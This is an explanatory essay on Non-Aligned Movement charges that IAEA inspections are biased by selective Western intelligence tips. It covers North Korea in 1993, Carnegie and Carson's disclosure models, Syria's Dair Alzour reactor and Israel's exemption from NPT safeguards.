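# Non-Aligned Movement charges of bias against inspectorates that rely on Western intelligence

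## How intelligence entered international inspections, and who objected

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them. Its inspectors count nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and take samples. Since the early 1990s the agency has also used intelligence from governments about possible violations by other countries, often gathered by spy satellites or secret agents. Many developing countries object, often jointly through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states. They argue that the intelligence comes mostly from the United States, Britain and Israel, and concerns countries with which those three governments are already in conflict.

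The central charge is selectivity. An inspectorate (any international body that checks whether states keep an agreement) is selective if it treats similar cases differently depending on a state's relations with the governments that supply the tips. It could be selective even if all its findings were true. An international inspectorate for artificial intelligence, if governments ever created one, would probably face the same charge, because one or two powers would supply most of its tips.

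### How the Non-Aligned Movement speaks

States that wanted to join neither the American nor the Soviet bloc formally set up the NAM in 1961. It has no founding charter or permanent secretariat, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's briefing *Non-Aligned Movement Reaffirms Multilateralism, Inclusive Trading System*. The NAM normally holds a summit every three years, and the host country is chair until the next one. Uganda is chair until 2027, and spoke for 121 members in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025). Between summits, members coordinate through their ambassadors in New York, who usually meet monthly.

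The Non-Aligned Movement had no chapter in Vienna, where the IAEA has its headquarters, until 2003. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank, called the Movement a formidable player in the agency's affairs and said Iran had considerable influence within it.

The chapter works through joint statements, which its chair reads out at the agency's meetings and which can be very mild. On 8 September 2003, when Iran's undeclared nuclear work had recently come to light, the chair thanked the agency's staff, welcomed Iran's growing cooperation and encouraged it to be fully transparent (Non-Aligned Movement, 2003). Four days later, with a draft resolution under discussion, the chapter was firmer. It said that the draft asked Iran for more than its treaties required, and that a deadline at the end of October would constrain the agency (Non-Aligned Movement, 2003).

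Statements like these are only a rough guide to what individual members think. The Movement decides by consensus, which "does not require or imply unanimity" under the working rules its ministers settled at Cartagena, Colombia (Non-Aligned Movement, 1996). Bargaining tends to soften the sharpest wording. In 2008, US officials showed journalists two versions of a text from a NAM ministerial meeting in Tehran (Taipei Times, 2008). Iran's draft affirmed its right to a nuclear fuel cycle; the later version omitted that phrase. The officials had an obvious interest in showing Iran isolated, and said only that unidentified NAM members had given them the papers. There is also pressure in the other direction. Potter and Mukhatzhanova, in *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement*, argue that a small subset of states has tended to dominate the Movement's nuclear politics, and Yew (2011), in *Diplomacy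 and Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, stresses that members differ in both views and interests.

Member governments vote individually, and they also issue statements in smaller groups when they want to go further. In November 2025, the IAEA adopted a resolution on Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. Iran and seven other countries, including Russia and China, then denounced it in a joint statement, according to The Caspian Post's *Iran and Seven Other Countries Release Joint Statement at IAEA* (2025), which cited Iranian media.

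### From an inspector's question to the Security Council

The IAEA's Secretariat, made up of the director general and the staff, carries out inspections and reports the results. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides how to respond to those reports, by vote if necessary. The agency's Statute, its founding treaty, reserves some Board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board filled those seats for 2026-27 this June, as the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) noted. The reserved seats probably help explain why, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2010, the NAM had a majority in the General Conference, where all IAEA members sit, but not on the Board.

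The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires any state that joins it without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and analysis the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from any of the state's peaceful nuclear activities to weapons. The state first submits an initial report listing the nuclear material it has, and inspectors then check whether the list is correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to look for things the state has not mentioned.

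"Many errors and mistakes occur in reporting", the IAEA said in 1993, and closer investigation normally clears up the discrepancies. If it does not, the agency can ask for more records and more access. Beyond routine visits, it can request a special inspection at undeclared places when it considers the state's information inadequate. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the access "essential and urgent" and demand it without waiting for any dispute procedure to finish.

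The last step is a non-compliance finding, a formal Board decision that the state has breached its safeguards agreement. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Security Council can impose sanctions. A separate article of the safeguards agreement allows the Board to report the weaker conclusion that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

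None of this requires proof of a weapons programme. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, so the Board can judge each case as it sees fit and others can easily misread the result. She separates the Secretariat's technical work from the Board's decision, which can be political. The politics do not always hurt the accused state. In an analysis of the safeguards system, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, complains that the Board took until the end of 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance because governments were hoping for a negotiated settlement. In the Center's view, the answer had been obvious for more than three years.

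### Iraq's hidden programme

Until 1991 the agency had little use for tips, because it concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared. According to the Belfer Center's reconstruction, the agency reasoned that any secret programme would have links to the declared one, so careful accounting at declared sites would expose it. Iraq built a large secret weapons programme with no obvious links to its declared one. Inspectors checked what Iraq had declared and missed the secret programme, which came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

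If a state can hide a programme away from its declared sites, inspectors need information about where to look. The agency can gather some of this itself, but its annual safeguards budget is little more than 3 percent of the New York City police budget, by the Belfer Center's comparison, and it has far less ability to collect intelligence than a large intelligence service. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) describes the two kinds of organisation as complementary, because intelligence agencies are better at detecting the first signs of secret work, while inspectorates can gain access to sites because states regard them as legitimate. Acton considers sharing between them critical to verification but concedes that it is controversial.

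### North Korea, 1992-93

The first real test came within a year, with North Korea. It had joined the NPT in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. Before North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May, the agency had officially known of one small research reactor and a related test assembly. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, North Korea now listed another reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was actually a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and told them that it had separated this in a single run in 1990 and that there was no more.

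The inspectors took samples. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and the liquid waste from the separation carries traces of the same mix. Plutonium and waste from one run should therefore match each other and the declared history of the fuel. By July 1992 the results showed that the plutonium matched neither the fuel history nor the waste. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from an American government laboratory, former IAEA staff recall Hans Blix, the director general, saying that there were two gloves and they did not fit. They also recall that the North Koreans had allowed the sampling without knowing how much it could reveal, since the agency had acquired the techniques only recently, because of Iraq.

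So the doubt began with the agency's own measurements, but the evidence of where to look for the missing waste came from the United States. It gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that were absent from the initial report. Both were of a type that usually stores nuclear waste, and Fischer writes that both were disguised with trees and other camouflage. The images belonged to intelligence agencies and were not commercially available.

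Agency officials had already briefly visited two suspected waste sites in September 1992. One turned out to have nothing to do with nuclear work, which shows that such leads can be wrong and that a short visit can settle the matter. At the other, the officials saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, but later information suggested that it also had a level below ground. Blix asked to go back and take samples, and to see another site near a declared waste store.

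North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. (The IAEA now uses "third-party information" to mean information about a state that comes from neither that state nor the agency's own inspections.) In its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which Blix sent to all members, the agency replied that samples and North Korea's own declarations had cast doubt on the initial report, so it could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. It added that a military label did not exempt a place from inspection, though Blix offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets.

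On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. At a closed Board meeting later that month, the staff showed the governors satellite images for the first time. The series showed a waste area gradually disappearing under earth, grass and trees. On 25 February the Board endorsed Blix's request without a vote and asked him to report back within a month.

North Korea answered on 12 March by announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. Its government accused the Secretariat of acting on "intelligence information" fabricated by the United States, "a belligerent party". It told other developing countries that it was also defending their common interests. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply.

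In his report to the Board, Blix based the finding of non-compliance on denied access and nowhere treated the images as proof of a violation. The agency's samples had raised the question, the American images had shown where an answer might lie, and the breach was the refusal to let anyone look. The accusation of fabrication therefore did not affect the legal basis for the decision, but it was still relevant. Without the images, the agency would still have had unanswered requests for records, but it would hardly have known to demand access to those two buildings.

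The accusation also went untested. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it was due to take effect, and a deal with Washington the next year put off inspection of the two sites for at least five years. By Fischer's account, the IAEA still could not say at the end of 1995 whether the initial report was complete. He nonetheless counts the images as a useful precedent for the agency's access to national intelligence, though the governments whose sites appeared in such images had reason to see the precedent differently.

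The agency meanwhile sought broader powers. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which obliges a state to provide more information and gives inspectors wider access to places relevant to nuclear work. It binds only the states that adopt it. The wider access also made tips more useful, because inspectors had more places to choose from.

### Four separate charges

North Korea's statement of 12 March 1993 is angry and in places wild, but it contains four different complaints that have all come up again in later disputes. It is easy to treat them all as a single charge of "bias", but an answer to one often doesn't address the others.

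The *selective supply* complaint is that governments with satellites and agents choose what to tell inspectors and about whom, and have little reason to inform on their friends. Showing that a tip was true does not answer this complaint, which is about the tips these governments withhold.

The charge of *unequal coverage* is that inspection rules apply to some states and sites but not others. North Korea accused IAEA officials of bias because they demanded access to North Korean bases while ignoring a demand to inspect American ones in South Korea. The standing example for the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is Israel, which has not joined the NPT. The Non-Aligned Movement (2021) told the IAEA's General Conference that unsafeguarded Israeli facilities were a continuing danger. Even if governments supplied intelligence on all states impartially, the gap would remain, because the agency cannot enforce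 an obligation that a state never accepted.

Another objection concerns *unproven or hidden evidence*. The tip may be false, and the accused state may not see enough of it to reply. The usual defence is that inspection shows whether a tip is true. The Belfer Center argues that a tip about a particular place is easy to test by going there, and that a falsely accused state should want the inspectors to come. This argument works well for buildings, but less well for a document or an informant's story, where there may be nothing to visit.

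In *leakage*, information flows the other way, from inspectors to hostile governments. North Korea claimed that opening one military site would legitimise American espionage and lead to demands for the next, until all its installations were exposed. Iraq made a similar accusation against the UN commission that inspected it in the 1990s. The complaint applies whether the accused state is innocent or guilty. It also weakens the Belfer Center's argument about false tips, because a government that expects inspectors' notes to reach an enemy's air force has a reason to keep inspectors out even when it has no nuclear secret to protect.

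## Who can supply tips, and what they choose to share

The charge of selective supply is hard to prove or refute because governments do not announce the tips they withhold. But political scientists have used declassified American documents, among other sources, to study when governments share what they know about other countries' violations and when they withhold it. Their work explains much of the pattern that developing countries complain about.

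### Few governments have much to tell

Most tips about a hidden nuclear site start with a satellite or aerial photograph, an intercepted message or a human source, and only a large intelligence service can collect these regularly. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a study of how international bodies handle secret information, Carnegie and Carson call the United States the leader in intelligence. They also credit Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Britain, Germany, France and Israel with strong services, but the list is rough because it relies on a magazine's ranking of spy agencies. India and Pakistan belong to the NAM, but both built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, so neither seems likely to volunteer to help police it.

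Governments could in principle let the IAEA do its own spying, though it would be expensive. Carnegie and Carson think this unlikely, because states regard intelligence as a core part of their sovereignty and suspect that an international body would spy on them. That suspicion would presumably be strong among the developing countries that object to American tips.

The IAEA depends on what members decide to hand over. Jenkins reports in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* that two former Secretariat officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, consider the lack of a transparent process for this a structural weakness.

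### The disclosure dilemma

A government that finds evidence of someone else's violation has a reason to share it, since exposure may bring pressure on the violator. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because the target of an intercepted phone call will change phones if the call is published, and an official may be imprisoned or killed if the government publishes something only that official knew. Carnegie and Carson call the gain from sharing an "incrimination benefit" and the harm an "adaptation cost". A government faces a disclosure dilemma when both are substantial.

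Disclosing intelligence can do harm quickly. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that could help document mass graves, and Serbian leaders went back and destroyed the graves. In 1962 the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, with great diplomatic success. The following March the CIA director circulated a damage assessment concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

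If a government leaves out the sensitive details, inspectors can do little with the bare conclusion, and other governments cannot tell whether an interested party is misleading them. Sharing the full evidence only with close allies protects the secret but may not persuade enough countries. In Carnegie and Carson's example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA Board.

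Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an inspectorate that can keep secrets. The supplying state gives the details to a few officials, who store them securely, check them against other information and publish only a conclusion. If the inspectorate can also visit sites, it can use the tip to decide where to look, then report what its own inspectors found without having to reveal the tip. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some kind of confidentiality process.

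In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea on the IAEA, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and all countries that had pursued nuclear weapons. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The first result is easy to believe, but its size is less certain. The study compares the periods before and after the reforms, and Carnegie and Carson themselves think the end of the Cold War made reform at the IAEA politically possible. That change could have made governments readier to share intelligence even without the reforms, as could the shock of finding Iraq's secret programme. Statistical controls help with this, but the IAEA is a single case. The count of secret disclosures also leaves out any that never became known.

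Better protection for shared intelligence helps governments that want to share a tip but fear the consequences. More important for the charge of bias, it does not persuade governments that don't want to share. Carnegie and Carson assume that states protect themselves and their friends, partly because a strong ally is useful and partly because an ally is easier to press in private. They therefore expect better protection to produce more tips particularly about rivals. They write that states can "turn the spigot of sensitive information on and off" to shape what gets scrutinised. Carnegie and Carson favour giving inspectorates more intelligence, so this is hard to dismiss as a hostile reading.

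### Keeping violations quiet to protect the rules

Favouritism is one reason to withhold a tip. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) gives another, which applies even to a government that wants the rules to survive.

If an enforcer, such as the United States, discovers that state A is secretly building a bomb and tells state B, B may start building one too. B might feel directly threatened by A, or it might conclude that cheating is more common than it thought and does little harm to a state's reputation. The article calls these the threat mechanism and the pessimism mechanism.

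In the formal version, B gains *b* from having a bomb, plus extra security *d* if A has one too, and it values keeping the rule at *Ω*. If *Ω* lies between *b* and *b + d*, B keeps the rule while it believes that A does, and breaks it once it knows that A has not. The enforcer does best to publicise A's violation if exposure will make A stop, or if B would keep the rule anyway. It does best to hide the violation if exposure would not stop A and would lead B to break the rule too.

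Hiding it works only as long as B gives silence the benefit of the doubt. When B hears nothing, there are two possibilities. A may have had little to gain and stayed honest, which has probability *p*. Or A may have cheated while the enforcer, too weak to reverse it, kept quiet, which has probability *(1 − p)(1 − q)*, where *q* is the chance that the enforcer is strong enough to make A give in. B stays in line if

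*p(Ω − b) > (1 − p)(1 − q)(b + d − Ω)*.

This condition is harder to satisfy the more often B thinks the enforcer hides things. Carnegie and Carson accept that such hiding can erode confidence in the rules, and suggest that a monitor with less discretion might help.

They then compared the model with American behaviour in thirteen cases. The United States hid what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. It publicised its information about Brazil, Argentina, Algeria, Libya, North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, and Iraq after 1990. The American choice matched the model's prediction in all thirteen cases, although they concede that Washington had other reasons for silence over Pakistan.

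Iraq is on both lists. According to Carnegie and Carson, American officials saw little chance of stopping Iraq before 1990 and a much better one afterwards, when they could assemble a coalition against it. Changing relations between the two countries could also explain why Iraq is on both lists, since Washington had leaned towards Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. One case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

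The United States did not hide the nuclear programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, even though both depended on American protection. This is evidence against the view that it simply hides its friends' programmes and exposes its enemies'. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Carnegie and Carson count private sharing with other governments as publicity, and the IAEA did not necessarily receive a tip in every case they list as "publicised".

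The five hidden cases are also difficult to use against the agency, because only Iraq had joined the NPT at the time. A tip about any of the other four countries would not have shown a breach of the treaty. The record is good evidence that the United States sometimes conceals other countries' nuclear programmes, but rather thin evidence of how often it has withheld tips on which the IAEA could have acted.

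### What withholding does to the odds

Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many tips governments withhold, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the supplying state has 50 rivals and 50 partners, and 10 states in each group are secretly violating the rules. The supplier watches its rivals a little more closely, so it detects 60 percent of the violators among them and 50 percent of those among its partners. All the tips it gives the inspectorate are true, but it reports 90 percent of the rivals it catches and only 10 percent of the partners.

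| | Rivals | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| States | 50 | 50 |
| Violators | 10 | 10 |
| Violators the supplier detects | 6 | 5 |
| Violators the inspectorate hears about | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| States with no tip against them | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Violators among those states | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Chance that a state with no tip is a violator | about 10% | about 19% |

(The fractions are averages, as if the same situation came up many times.)

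An inspectorate that followed its tips would make no mistakes, but it would spend more than nine-tenths of its visits on the supplier's rivals, even though rivals and partners cheat equally often. The supplier's closer watching of rivals explains little of this imbalance. If the supplier passed on 90 percent of what it knew about both groups, the inspectorate would hear of 5.4 cheating rivals and 4.5 cheating partners.

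The bottom row of the table gives the chance that a state is a violator when the inspectorate has received no tip about it. Before any tips arrive, that chance is 20 percent for every state. It falls by about half for a rival of the supplier, because the supplier would probably have reported a rival's violation, but it hardly changes for a partner. If a share *v* of the states are violators and the supplier reports each violator with probability *r*, the chance that a state with no tip is a violator is *v(1 − r)/(1 − vr)*. Here *r* is 0.54 for rivals and 0.05 for partners. An inspectorate that found the absence of tips equally reassuring for both groups would be making an error that favours the supplier's partners.

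The supplying state could answer that its partners cheat less. That may be true, and a lopsided list of accused states does not by itself prove selectivity. But the formula implies that, at these reporting rates, silence about a partner is as reassuring as silence about a rival only if about 11 percent of partners are violators, roughly half the rate among rivals.

The example also shows how better secrecy could help an inspectorate hear of more violators while skewing its tips further toward the supplier's rivals. Suppose that before the inspectorate improved its security, the supplier felt safe sharing only 30 percent of what it knew about rivals, and the same 10 percent about partners. The inspectorate would have heard of 1.8 rivals and 0.5 partners. After the reform, it hears of more than twice as many violators in total, but the ratio of rivals to partners rises from under 4 to 1 to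 nearly 11 to 1.

True findings therefore do not refute a charge of selectivity. But selectivity does not give the accused states a defence either, because every rival the supplier reported had broken the rules, whether or not the inspectorate also caught the supplier's partners.

### Dair Alzour: a true tip that came late

A supplying state can also choose when to share. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour (also known as al-Kibar) in eastern Syria. The United States had seen Israel's evidence before the attack but did not brief Congress, the press or the IAEA until 24 April 2008, more than seven months later. American officials said the building had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help.

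Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, complained the next day that the agency had not received the information in time to check it. He also criticised Israel for using force before inspectors could establish the facts. President George W. Bush said a few days later that earlier disclosure might have led to retaliation or a wider confrontation. He had also wanted the briefing to send a message to North Korea and Iran, he said, so diplomacy had some influence on its timing.

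A serious argument for not telling the inspectors before the strike is that a request for access would have warned Syria, which could have refused it, as North Korea did in 1993, and gone on building. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have risked spreading radioactive material. But the need for surprise cannot explain waiting seven months after the strike to tell the inspectors, because Syria already knew what had been destroyed.

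Syria used the interval to clear the ruins and build on the site again. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused further access. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. Syria maintained that the site had been a conventional military base, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month.

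Little more came out until 2024, when inspectors took samples at three other locations connected with Dair Alzour. At one of them they found a significant number of natural uranium particles, some consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government could not explain the particles, but in June 2025 it promised the agency unrestricted access.

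The breakthrough came from Syria itself. Its foreign minister said that his government had written to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 to disclose nuclear material and invite inspectors, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). He called this Syria's "own initiative", The New Region reported. That may be a little generous, since Syria may well have expected the matter to come out anyway. Axios also reported that Israel and the United States had been closely watching one facility, "Site 99", for two years, and Israeli officials said that Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project there.

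In August Rafael Grossi, the agency's current director general, visited a store of natural uranium metal outside Damascus and another site holding large quantities of graphite, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. Inspectors also watched the excavation at Dair Alzour. The agency concluded that the former government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). A Greek report, Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026), puts the uranium at 73 tonnes, 55 of them in fuel rods. Grossi said the reactor had been almost finished and lacked only its fuel. He did not call the project military, but he said a reactor of this type was very good at producing material for weapons.

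Israel and the United States had therefore been right about the reactor. ElBaradei complained that they had decided when the agency could start work by choosing when to share what they knew, and by then the best evidence was buried. The state in question was also at odds with both of them, while Israel's own nuclear programme remained outside the agency's full inspections. Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reported that the Board of Governors closed the Syrian case on 9 September 2026, nineteen years after the strike.

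## Israel and the states the rules do not reach

Israel supplied evidence in the Syrian case and has also supplied evidence against Iran, most famously a nuclear archive that its agents took from Tehran in 2018. Israel has never joined the NPT, and most outside observers believe it has nuclear weapons. For Arab governments and much of the NAM, the selectivity charge is mainly that a government outside the treaty can supply a tip that leads to inspections of a treaty member, but the member cannot do the same in return. If Iran gave the IAEA a genuine photograph of something suspicious at Israel's Dimona reactor, the agency would have no right to inspect the site.

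### What Israel lets inspectors see

Israel belongs to the IAEA, but the duty to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, comes from the NPT, not from IAEA membership. Israel has an older kind of agreement that covers only particular items. In practice, the agency inspects one small research facility there, as the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in 2013. The facility is the Soreq centre near Tel Aviv, where the United States supplied the reactor.

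Dimona, in the southern desert, is not covered by the agreement. Outside experts generally think Israel made the plutonium for its weapons there. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, Arab states sought access to Dimona, among other things, when they put a resolution on Israel to the IAEA's members in 2015.

According to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and says it would join the NPT only after a broader Middle East peace settlement. Its delegates repeatedly say it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. In December 2006 its prime minister made a remark that many governments took as an admission, and a NAM summit later condemned the remark. Iran's delegate told the agency in 2009 that inspectors should go and establish who was telling the truth, and offered to pay for the trip.

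Without access, the agency knows little that it can report. The IAEA (2010) recorded a complaint from Egypt on behalf of the NAM, which had asked the Secretariat for all its information on Israel's facilities, including past nuclear transfers to Israel. The Secretariat could not even list the sites that a comprehensive agreement would cover. The NAM then asked what the Secretariat had done to find out and what member states had replied.

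The request is odd coming from a movement that distrusts information from third parties, but it makes sense as a test of whether governments supply intelligence selectively. Several governments presumably know a good deal about Dimona, but the NAM could see no sign that any of them had shared it with the agency.

Israel's neighbours have meanwhile taken on more obligations. An IAEA statement published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the changes in the region since 2019. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates gave up their small quantities protocols, which exempt countries with very little nuclear material from most routine checks. Sudan accepted a stricter version of the protocol, and the State of Palestine brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force.

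### The promise of 1995

Arab governments say that Israel's position is unfair, and that other countries promised to address it in return for a concession Arab governments have already made.

The NPT came into force in 1970 for an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. At the same conference they adopted a resolution on the Middle East, in which they noted with concern that the region still had nuclear facilities without safeguards and called on every state there to join the treaty and accept comprehensive safeguards. The resolution did not name Israel, but the members did so in 2000, when they welcomed the fact that every other state in the region had joined.

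In a debate recorded by the IAEA (2014), Lebanon's delegate said that the Middle East resolution was one of the decisions that had led to the indefinite extension. If the Arab states had insisted on another fixed term, they could have made the next renewal depend on progress with Israel. By accepting a permanent treaty, they gave up that leverage and got only the resolution in exchange.

Governments that refuse to condemn Israel accept part of this argument. The European Union said in 2015 that the resolution would remain valid until its goals were achieved (IAEA, 2015). Brazil, which abstained on that year's resolution about Israel, warned that neglecting the issue could call into question the commitments behind the extension.

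The NPT's members tried to fulfil the promise in 2010, when they agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but the conference did not take place. Israel said that it had attended five rounds of preparatory talks, that Iran and Syria had boycotted them, and that certain Arab states had then ended them. Egypt blamed one of the governments responsible for convening the conference, clearly meaning the United States. When the treaty's members met again in 2015, they could not agree on a final document, largely because of the same dispute.

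The treaty's members, above all the United States, Britain and Russia, made the promise in the 1995 resolution. Those three sponsored the resolution and keep the treaty's official documents. Israel never agreed to the resolution and so cannot have broken it, and the IAEA did not make the promise either. The Arab complaint is therefore strongest against the United States, which is also a leading supplier of intelligence to the inspectors.

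In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the UN Security Council directly asked Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel did not do so, and the Council has never penalized it for this.

### Five votes on "Israeli nuclear capabilities"

The Arab states have pressed the issue mainly at the IAEA's General Conference. In its 2009 resolution *Israeli nuclear capabilities*, the Conference expressed concern about those capabilities, called on Israel to join the NPT and accept comprehensive safeguards, and urged the director general to work towards that end. The resolution was not binding on Israel.

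The resolution passed by a few votes after two attempts to delay it failed, as the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2009) details. Canada moved to adjourn the debate, which would have ended the matter for the year, and lost by 53 votes to 45. Sweden, for the European Union, asked for a pause to consult, which failed on a tie of 49 to 49. Arab states brought similar drafts four more times in the next six years and lost each vote.

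| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | 32 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | Rejected |

Russia's delegate explained in a 2013 debate recorded by the IAEA that the Arab states had held back their draft in 2011 and 2012 so as not to endanger the planned conference. They sought a vote again when the conference still had no date.

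Support for the Arab text hardly changed over these years, while opposition grew by a third. American diplomacy probably explains some of the early losses. In 2010 the United States asked for a one-year moratorium, arguing that a confrontation in Vienna could damage new peace talks and jeopardize the 2012 conference. Israel also lobbied, and according to JTA it sent diplomats to several countries before the 2015 vote.

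The change is clearest within the NAM, whose leaders had formally condemned Israel's arsenal and backed discussion of it at the agency. In 2009 no NAM member voted against the resolution. In 2015 Iran spoke for the Movement in support of the same demands, but only 39 of the 75 members that took part voted for the draft. Another 26 abstained, and ten voted against it, including Kenya, Panama and Rwanda.

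States that abstained were not necessarily content with Israel's position. Thailand voted for the resolution in 2009 but abstained in later years. It said in 2015 that it did not disagree with the substance and wanted to help keep a positive atmosphere. Brazil abstained all five times while saying that Israel should join the treaty.

On the same day as the 2015 defeat, members voted on a general resolution about safeguards in the Middle East. A paragraph calling on all states in the region to join the NPT passed by 126 votes to 1, with only Israel voting against. The United States was one of 13 abstainers, which led Egypt to ask how a guardian of the treaty could decline to support a call to join it. The whole resolution then passed with 126 in favour and none against. European governments voted for this resolution and against the one that named Israel.

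States agree very widely that Israel should accept full safeguards, but much less widely that the agency should single it out. Israel's supporters can fairly say that the Conference has refused to condemn it, but the Conference has not endorsed the exemption.

The question of Israel's nuclear facilities has stayed on the IAEA's agenda. Qatar called for placing them under IAEA safeguards in September 2023 (QNA, *Qatar Calls on Subjecting Israel's Nuclear Facilities to IAEA Safeguards*, 2023), and the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2024) lists the question for debate in September 2024. Kuwait requested another discussion on behalf of the Arab states in 2025. The Permanent Mission of Israel to the IAEA (2025) replied that a growing majority had rejected earlier drafts. The general resolution on safeguards in the Middle East still passes easily, with 120 votes in favour in September 2025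 (Ahram Online, *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East*, 2025).

### Israel's own complaint of unequal treatment

Israel says the Arab states are the ones being selective. In 2010 its delegate pointed out that other countries had also stayed out of the NPT, but only Israel faced a resolution of this kind. Those countries include two NAM members, India and Pakistan. India abstained in all five votes, objecting that the text contained matters unrelated to the agency. Pakistan, which has not joined the treaty either, voted every time in favour of calling on Israel to join.

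This is a good argument against the NAM as a judge of double standards, but it is weaker as a defence. The Arab states answer that Israel singles itself out, because it is the only country in the Middle East outside the treaty and the 1995 promise was about that region.

Israel also objects, though this gets less attention, that the Middle East and South Asia group has not admitted it. The agency organises much of its business through such regional groups. In September, Israel (2025) called its exclusion long-standing discrimination and asked that it and other "arealess" states be allowed to join their natural groups. Israel is therefore partly outside the agency's politics as well as outside its inspections, and its neighbours bear some responsibility for that.

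It also argued in 2010 that the whole subject was beyond the agency's powers. Its delegate said that the Conference was not the guardian of the NPT and that the Statute required the agency to respect states' sovereign right not to sign treaties. That is a sound objection to compelling Israel to accept inspections, but a much weaker one to a non-binding request.

### "No double standard"

Grossi answered the whole complaint on legal grounds at a press conference on 18 November 2026. "There is no double standard", he said, adding that there would be one only if Israel belonged to the NPT and he treated it differently from Iran. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, quoted the remark the same day in order to attack it. L'Antidiplomatico's *L'Iran accusa l'AIEA di doppi standard sul nucleare rispetto a Israele* reports the quotation as Baghaei gave it.

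Grossi's answer is legally correct. The agency could press North Korea in 1993 because North Korea had signed a safeguards agreement. Israel has signed no such agreement covering Dimona, so the agency cannot find it in breach. Israel's delegate was right to say in 2009 that his country had violated no treaty, and Iran's was right to reply that this was no surprise, since Israel had not joined treaties such as the NPT.

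Iran's government has in effect accepted Grossi's test. In a statement of 23 October 2026, published by Mehr News Agency (2026), its mission in Vienna demanded that the agency treat every state fairly "under the legal instruments applicable to it". The mission then cited the difference in scrutiny between Iran and Israel as a clear example of double standards, but this does not follow, because different instruments apply to the two states.

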